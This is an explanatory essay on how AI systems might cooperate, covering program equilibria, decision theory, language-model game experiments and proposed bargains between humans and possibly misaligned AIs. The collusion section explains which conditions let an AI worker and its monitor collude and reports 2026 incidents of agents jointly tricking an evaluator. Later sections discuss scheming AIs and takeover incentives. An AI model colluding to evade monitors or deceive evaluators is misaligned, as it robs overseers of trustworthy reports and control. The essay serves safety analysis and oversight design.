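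Other fixes for tit-for-tat also have weaknesses. A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats its last move if the payoff was good and switches if it was bad. After a mistake, two such players both defect once and then return to cooperation. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that this strategy does better than generous tit-for-tat in evolutionary models. But it cooperates every other round with a partner who always defects, so that partner averages 3, as much as it would by cooperating. The strategy proposed in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness* forgives defections for as long as noise could explain them, which requires knowing the error rate. If 5% of moves are mistakes, noise could easily explain 8 defections in reply to 100 cooperative moves, but probably not 15.

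### Reading each other's code

Programs that meet only once can still cooperate if each can read the other's source code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which players submit such programs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 3, and a player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1.

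The program just compares two texts, but they match only if the programmers write exactly the same text. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games, says an extra space would break the arrangement. Looser comparisons are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner apparently contained such words but defected anyway.

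### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison with a mathematical proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot, provided that FairBot's proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that when about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty were given a version of this puzzle, about 95% wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

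Both programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", the theorem implies that it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that both programs cooperate. The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that S has a proof.
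2. Together, these give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. FairBots cooperate whenever such a proof exists. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. That is exactly what S states, so we have now proved S.
5. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

FairBot's search can go on without limit, but a real program has to stop somewhere. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the cooperation result for programs that consider only proofs of up to k characters. The programs cooperate once k is large enough, even if different people wrote them in different ways, but both defect if k is too small for a proof to fit. Cooperation therefore requires some reasoning power, but not an unlimited amount. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since confirmed the bounded result with the proof checker Lean in *Formalization,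 Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect. Although it looks friendlier than FairBot, two copies with enough reasoning power defect against each other, because Löb's theorem works as well for proving defection as for proving cooperation. Less capable copies would find no proof and cooperate, but they would be easy to exploit. For example, a copy limited to proofs of ten characters couldn't prove that an opponent who always defects will defect, so it would cooperate with that opponent.

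Noise does less damage when programs play a single round than in repeated play, because there is no next round to retaliate in. In a version by Critch and colleagues, each program tries to prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and if it succeeds, it cooperates with probability q. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

The time needed to find proofs is a more serious obstacle. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that programs which tried a known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. That works for short programs that someone has already analysed. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove much about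 the output of large neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems.

### Running the other program

A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what the opponent does. If both programs always did this, they would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates unconditionally. The other programs in the chain then copy that choice. With ε = 5%, the chain contains 20 programs on average.

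Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, and it has a similar limit on generosity. If ε is above one third, an opponent can gain by defecting some of the time. The program also passes on mistakes, as tit-for-tat does. If every program in the chain of simulations has a 1% chance of making the wrong choice, two players using ε = 5% will each cooperate only about 86% of the time. Raising ε to 30% shortens the chain and increases the cooperation rate to 97%.

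With three players, every program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine when each one stops simulating. Developers don't all have to choose the same method, because *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other.

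| What the program does | Tolerates differences in code? | Works on a neural network that nobody understands? | Works if the code is secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the texts | No | Yes | No |
| Searches for a proof | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Runs the other program | Yes | Yes | No |

### When the code is partly hidden

Publishing code doesn't help AI systems cooperate if a developer can secretly run something else. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other program observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an AI has the same weakness if the AI can tell tests from real use, because it can then choose to behave well only during tests. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation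 of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might change its own goals to become trustworthy, but this would work only if others could observe the change.

Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs that received only a clue about which program they faced. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the clue removed. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. When the programs required 80% confidence, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence needed a transparency of at most 0.14, but programs that required certainty cooperated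 fully only when they could identify their opponents exactly.

These thresholds depend on the payoffs and on the eight programs, so they don't predict when real AI systems will cooperate. But they show that a bounded agent that accepts good evidence can cooperate in cases where one that insists on proof can't, though it may sometimes trust the wrong partner.

### Reasoning from similarity

Two copies of the same AI might cooperate without playing repeatedly or reading any code. Barasz and colleagues trace the argument to Rapoport in the 1960s. Two good students who work on the same sum will get the same answer, so a player who faces someone just like itself can expect the other to make the same choice. If only matching choices are possible, each player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

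The players don't have to match perfectly. An evidential decision theorist judges an act by what to expect after learning that one has chosen it. Let p be the probability that the other player chooses alike. Cooperating is then worth 3p, and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better when

3p > 5 − 4p

or when p is above 5/7, about 71%.

Causal decision theorists object that an act should be judged only by its effects. The two players choose separately, so neither can affect the other's choice, and each scores higher by defecting whatever the other does. A causal reasoner therefore defects even against a perfect copy of itself. Evidential reasoners point out that they score 3 against their copies, while causal reasoners score 1. Causal reasoners reply that each player would still have scored higher by defecting, given what the other did.

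Both sides maximize expected utility and differ only over which probabilities to use, so assuming that an AI is ideally rational isn't enough to predict whether it will cooperate with a copy of itself. The disagreement matters less when programs can read each other's code. Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their answers at the same moment. A causal reasoner might want one of them to print "defect" at the last second, but a program that did so would not be FairBot, and its opponent would have defected too. Even a causal reasoner has good reason to submit FairBot, because the code it submits affects the other program's choice.

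Erratic behaviour can weaken the argument from similarity. Suppose two copies share a tendency either to cooperate or to defect, with equal probability, and each copy independently departs from it with probability ε. They make the same choice with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². At ε = 10% this is 82%, so the evidential reasoner values cooperating at 2.46 and defecting at 1.72. At ε = 20% it is 68%, and the values are 2.04 for cooperating and 2.28 for defecting. Defecting becomes the better choice when ε rises above about 17%.

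That calculation assumes noise affects the decision itself. If the copies always reach the same decision and only carry it out unreliably, deciding to cooperate is better at any error rate below 50%. Copies that often change their minds can also still make the same choice if they change together, for instance because both respond to the same news.

A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself give agents a reason to cooperate. Two agents that each cooperate at random 95% of the time, independently of each other, will agree in 90.5% of games. But if one of them already knows the 95% figure, it learns nothing more about the other from its own choice, so even an evidential reasoner would defect. This could apply to language models, because developers usually add some randomness to the models' answers.

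### What language models do

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each model received the rules, the history of play and the number of rounds (ten). The table shows three models' cooperation rates in this and similar games.

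| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| After the opponent cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the opponent defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| In the last round | 56.9% | 0% | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and then always defected, as if it were protecting its reputation while that was still useful. Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperated even in the last round, when people cooperate only 10–20% of the time. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it failed to reason backward from the end. If it does value cooperation, its choice could be fully rational, because it cares about more than the payoffs in the prompt.

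The comparison between models isn't entirely fair because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against simple fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. But this difference can't explain most of the gap in cooperation, since GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated even after its opponent had.

All three models forgave far fewer than a third of defections. Two players who followed Claude Opus 4.6's rates in a long game would cooperate only about 38% of the time, compared with about 82% if they forgave a third of defections. But some of Claude's opponents always defected, so its low rate of forgiveness may have been sensible in this experiment.

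Some evidence suggests that more reasoning lowers cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-4o a one-off choice between keeping its money and contributing it to a group of four. Contributions were doubled and divided equally, so the model would get back only half of what it gave. It cooperated much less often when it reasoned step by step or reconsidered its answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models become free-riders in similar games. A selfish player who understands a one-off game should keep the money, so the models may have cooperated less partly because reasoning helped them understand the game.

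Stronger models can be more or less cooperative than weaker ones. Affonso found that cooperation depended more on a model's developer than on its size, generation or reasoning ability. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These opposite changes make it hard to predict how models released since the study would behave.

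Some models cooperate whether or not they will meet their partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. With changing partners, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. A selfish opponent could easily exploit cooperation like Qwen's, which isn't reciprocal.

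Language models could also write programs to play for them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in games where players submit programs that read their opponent's code. This might avoid the difficulty of proving things about neural networks, because a short program can be easy to analyse even if the model that wrote it is not. It would only work if the model could not override the program afterwards.

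### When cooperation is collusion

Some safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other. In a debate, each AI is supposed to expose the other's lies, and a monitoring system should report misbehaviour by the AI it watches. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this can be a prisoner's dilemma too. If each AI would gain by reporting the other, but both would rather neither reported than both did, then keeping quiet is cooperation and reporting is defection, so people should hope that both defect.

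Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents in 2026, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others, which looked individually irrational.

Conditions that help AIs cooperate for our benefit can also help them collude against us. Using the same model as both worker and monitor makes it more likely that they will make the same choices. Letting them inspect each other's code makes it easier to check a monitor's promise not to report misbehavior, and pairing them repeatedly lets the worker reward the monitor's silence. Overseers can use different models, change the pairings, and inspect the systems without letting the AIs inspect each other. These precautions would also make honest cooperation harder, so they make more sense for monitors than for AIs that negotiate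 on behalf of different people.

Noise may disrupt collusion more than it disrupts ordinary cooperation. Trading partners can forgive an occasional defection, but a conspiracy may be exposed the first time one member reports it. Suppose two AIs each have 20 opportunities to report the other, and each independently keeps quiet 90% of the time. The chance that neither ever reports is 0.81²⁰, or about 1.5%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance rises to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In both cases, a report only helps if someone takes it seriously.

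## Would bargains between humans and AI hold with an imperfect bargainer?

People could try to break up collusion between AI systems by paying one of them to report it. Some researchers propose larger bargains, in which AI systems would get property, legal rights or a share of the future in return for leaving humans in control. The case for these bargains is partly based on a theory of why countries go to war, and that theory assumes both sides are rational.

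### Why rational sides should settle

War destroys things that both sides want. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that two rational sides should therefore have some settlement available that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 to each of them. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost them a and b. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

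p − a < x < p + b

The bargaining range is the set of shares that both sides would accept instead of fighting. If A's chance of winning a fight, p, is 0.6 and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the total by fighting, both sides would accept any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7.

Now suppose A wrongly believes that its chance of winning is 0.85. It will demand at least 0.75, but B will give up no more than 0.7, so no bargain is possible. In general, A's overconfidence rules out a bargain when it exceeds the two costs combined, here 0.2. Underconfidence widens the range of possible bargains. If A thinks its chance is 0.4, it will accept anything above 0.3. Errors that cancel out on average can therefore still cause wars. If A's estimate is 0.25 too high half the time and 0.25 too low the other half, half of its disputes end in fighting.

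The costs in the formula are relative to the value of the prize. If an ideologically driven A comes to value the prize ten times as much and the damage from war stays the same, A's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A bargaining range still exists, from 0.59 to 0.7, but A now needs to be overconfident by only 0.11 to eliminate it.

### Why rational sides might still fight

Fearon gives three reasons why even rational sides might fail to settle, one of which is private information. Suppose B doesn't know whether A is weak, with a 0.6 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.8 chance. A weak A would accept a share of about 0.5, while a strong one would want 0.7. If B offers 0.7, it keeps 0.3 for certain. If it offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 when A is weak but has to fight when A is strong, which is worth only 0.1. If B thinks there is a 75% chance that A is weak, the lower offer is worth 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25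 × 0.1 = 0.4. That is more than 0.3, so B should make the lower offer and accept a 25% risk of war. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

Fearon doesn't count overconfidence caused by emotion, or by the difficulty of predicting a war, as a rational cause of fighting, because two ideal reasoners with the same information would reach the same estimate of how the war would go. Imperfect reasoning therefore adds to the causes that can lead even rational sides to war.

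A second reason is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing something worth 1 a year for ten years. Humans would have a 0.6 chance of defeating the AI today but only a 0.2 chance from next year on. A war would settle the division for good and reduce each side's expected payoff by 0.1 a year. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 a year to the humans, or 5 over ten years. If they wait, they might get everything this year, but after that the AI would never have to give them more than 0.3 a year, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Both sides would be better off if the AI could bind itself to giving humans 0.6 every year, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep that promise. The same reasoning can lead a state to sabotage a rival's AI project, as in MAIM.

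The third reason is that some stakes can't be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon thinks this is rarely the real obstacle, because the sides can usually add money to the deal, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families.

### Peace through contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI systems that are about as capable as humans and want different things. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner can delete or retrain it at will. An AI with unwanted goals can expect exactly that, so it has a reason to strike first, and people who foresee this have a reason to strike before it does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma:

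| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, since it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right makes AIs better off at humans' expense, so an AI would suspect humans meant to withdraw it later. A peace treaty would fail too, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

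They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce an agreement of that size, and both sides gain from it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. They cite evidence from human conflicts, including a randomized trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

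The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that both sides value distant trades as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but if the discount is too large, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. That condition is easy to meet with one trade a day, because it allows an annual discount of about 20%, but with one trade a year it requires almost unlimited patience.

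An erratic partner has the same effect as impatience. If the other side attacks at random once in every 1,000 rounds on average, peaceful trade is worth about 3,000 at most, and attacking first is worth more. Small, frequent trades protect peace only if the chance of a random attack is also very small.

Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side has to trust the other to keep trading. Suppose lasting trade is worth V to each side, and one side thinks the other will trade with probability q and attack otherwise. Trading is then worth qV and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so trading is better when

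q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

A side needs to be 91% sure of its partner when V = 5,100, but only 17% sure when V = 10,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace is harder to reach when the payoffs are close or when either side doubts that the other is rational. They reply that granting the rights would itself help, because it would show the AI that humans understand the benefits of trade and intend to pursue them. They would also deny AIs broad privacy rights, because these could hide the AIs' strength and make a miscalculated war more likely.

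A common objection is that an AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights such a conflict is nearly certain, so rights can at worst delay it. They would also forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons, and an AI with property would have something to lose by breaking these rules. But their answer depends on the prisoner's dilemma they started with. An AI that follows a rule against seizing power, or that already has enough of what it wants, might never have attacked. Suppose that without rights there is a 20% chance of an attack and an attack would have a 30% chance of success, so the risk of a successful attack is 6%. If rights halve the chance of an attack but raise its chance of success to 70%, that risk rises to 7%.

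### Would a superior AI spare humans for the sake of trade?

Even if AI becomes better than people at every job, both sides could benefit from trade because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers.

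Whether an AI would hire humans depends on which resource it is short of. Suppose a robot repairs a server using one unit of the AI's computing time and one unit of energy, while a human technician uses no computing time but needs five units of energy for food, heat and transport. If a unit of computing time is worth 100 to the AI and a unit of energy is worth 1, the robot uses resources worth 101 and the human uses resources worth 5, so the AI hires the human. If the values are reversed, the robot still uses resources worth 101 but the human uses resources worth 500, so the AI uses the robot. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would want to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark."

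Comparative advantage explains why an AI might prefer hiring people to ignoring them, but not why it would leave them their land and power stations. Suppose trade with humans is worth 100 a year to an AI, and the resources they own would be worth 1,000 a year if it took them. If the AI would lose the equivalent of 300 a year in a takeover, seizing everything is worth 700, which is more than trade. If it would lose 950, seizing everything is worth only 50, and trade is better. In this example, people's property is safe mainly because the AI would lose so much by taking it. An AI that was certain to win without losses would have no reason to bargain over resources. Salib and Goldstein include these losses in their argument and suggest increasing them, for instance with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover.

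Being useful has not always protected people's property. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants suspected of secretly practising Judaism and took all their assets. Portugal lost much of its commercial class, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade there. Religious zeal was one cause, but the Inquisition also kept the money while others bore most of the loss. A group of AIs could likewise seize human property if the AIs that gained from it were not the ones that depended on human labour.

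Property might be safer if many AIs with different goals owned things under the same laws, since each could fear that its own property would be taken next. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out this protection because it treats all AIs as a single player. They defend that choice by saying that copies with identical goals would act as one if they could coordinate.

### Paying a misaligned AI to cooperate

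Other proposals don't require a new legal system. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly wants power but has at most a 1% chance of getting it, and expects its developer to replace it soon with a more capable model. The developer would offer to fund the AI's goals, within limits, if it revealed its misalignment, stopped sabotaging safety research or pointed out security flaws. A foundation would hold the money, probably until people could check whether the AI had kept its word. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains that an AI that isn't sure of winning might cooperate if it had the option.

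Suppose the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, has a chance t of taking over, and believes with probability b that people will keep their side of the bargain. An offer of a share s of all future resources is worth bs to it, so it accepts when bs is greater than t. With t = 1% and b = 50%, any share above 2% is enough. If t were 30%, it would want more than 60%, and if t were higher than b, it would refuse even an offer of everything. An AI with modest wants would settle for much less. If a fixed amount would satisfy it completely, it should accept that amount whenever b is greater than t. The ideal maximizer with an unlimited goal is therefore one of the hardest agents to bargain with.

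These deals depend on several assumptions about the AI. The remedies in the table come from Redwood Research and from *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later essay on why such deals might fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals are stable | It agrees in one conversation and pursues something else in the next | Train it on documents about the deal, or buy only what people can check quickly |
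| Incentives change its behaviour | It accepts the deal but was never doing anything wrong | Pay only if it was really scheming and can really help |
| It believes human promises | Developers sometimes train models on invented facts | Build a record of kept promises, starting with small, immediate payments |
| It will still exist when payment is due | Its developer has retired it | Let trustees invest the money and spend it on the AI's goals |

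The last remedy works best for an AI that cares about something outside itself, such as animal welfare. If it cares only about its own experiences, the trustees would have to run it again. The AI also has to trust the trustees, because it is not a legal person and can't sue them. Redwood Research admits that binding the trustees by law might be hard, and suggests choosing people who care about the task. Raising the offer can make up for some distrust, but an implausibly large offer may look like a trick.

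People are imperfect bargainers too. The *Taxonomy* essay points out that an AI company can't promise a share of the future on behalf of humanity, and a commenter on the essay expects governments to object to private negotiations with dangerous systems. The essay therefore favours deals that both sides can complete soon. Such deals suit an AI that wants something now, but they may offer little to one with goals in the distant future.

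Paying for confessions also encourages false ones. Suppose 5% of models are scheming, and all the schemers confess when offered money, along with 20% of the other models. About one confession in five would be true. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* notes that even a real schemer may be unable to prove its guilt to sceptics, and suggests paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence.

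### Commitment races

Promises can help two sides reach a bargain, but a side can also use a binding commitment to take more of the gains. In the earlier example, A and B can agree on any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7. If A visibly binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 0.65, B does best to give in, since 0.35 is better than the 0.3 it expects from war. B can do the same by binding itself never to give up more than 0.55. Suppose they settle on 0.6 if neither binds itself.

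| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| A binds itself | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.30 |

Each side wants to be the only one that is bound, so each has a reason to commit before the other does. AI safety researchers call this a commitment race. Even ideally rational sides can both commit and end up at war. If they have to choose without seeing each other's choice, the game has an equilibrium in which each binds itself half the time and a quarter of disputes end in war. With greedier demands of 0.69 and 0.51, each would bind itself 90% of the time and 81% of disputes would end in war.

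An AI might be able to bind itself more firmly than a person can. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could visibly rewrite its own goals so that it would hate giving in to blackmail, or would want revenge even if taking it badly harmed the AI. A hurried or careless AI might commit itself before learning how strong its opponent is, or fail to notice that the opponent has already committed. It might also define blackmail so broadly that it treats an ordinary offer, such as payment for accepting oversight, as a threat. Miller and colleagues add that an AI's good reputation is less reassuring if the AI can rewrite its goals, because it could change them again.

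An ideologically driven party may be committed to its demands from the start, rather than adopting them as a bargaining strategy. If A's creed forbids accepting less than 0.65, a flexible B can still make peace by yielding. If B's creed also forbids giving up more than 0.55, they will fight even if both have accurate beliefs and neither is bluffing. Two strategic bargainers could reduce this danger by making their commitments conditional, for example by promising to split the gains from peace evenly with anyone who promises the same. Programs that read each other's code could check such promises, but a creed might not allow conditions.

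### Three difficult bargainers

An AI whose goals vary between copies is a poor partner for a deal that requires restraint from all of them. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping a promise not to sabotage anything, there is only a 37% chance that they all keep it. But if a deal requires evidence of sabotage, one honest copy may be enough. Even if each copy had only a 1% chance of coming forward, at least one of the 1,000 almost certainly would. The *Taxonomy* essay argues that inconsistent goals don't rule out simple deals, so long as the AI behaves better when people make an offer and responds to whether they honour it.

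If an AI ignores rewards, a bargain can't change what it does. Current models may be like this in some respects, since the outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman offered did not motivate better work. Developers can test for the problem by comparing an AI's behaviour with and without an offer, although an AI that ignores small rewards might still respond to large ones. An AI that ignores all rewards isn't necessarily hostile, because it may not want the spoils of a war either. If it is hostile, people have to rely on restricting what it can do. An AI that cares only about its reward signal is easy to satisfy, but anyone else who can control the signal may be able to offer it more than its developers do.

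If a goal is indivisible, neither side can offer the other a share of it. Suppose A wants complete control and values anything less at 0. Every division in the earlier range is worthless to A, while war is still worth 0.5. Offering money instead may fail, or even anger A, if A holds the goal sacred. In theory a lottery solves the problem. A 60% chance of complete control is worth 0.6 to A, and the remaining 40% chance is worth 0.4 to B, so both prefer the lottery to war. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result and can still expect 0.5 from fighting, so it will honour the result only if it can no longer fight. Mafia families can keep to their lotteries because the loser of one contract may win the next, but the loser of a draw for permanent control has no later draw to wait for.
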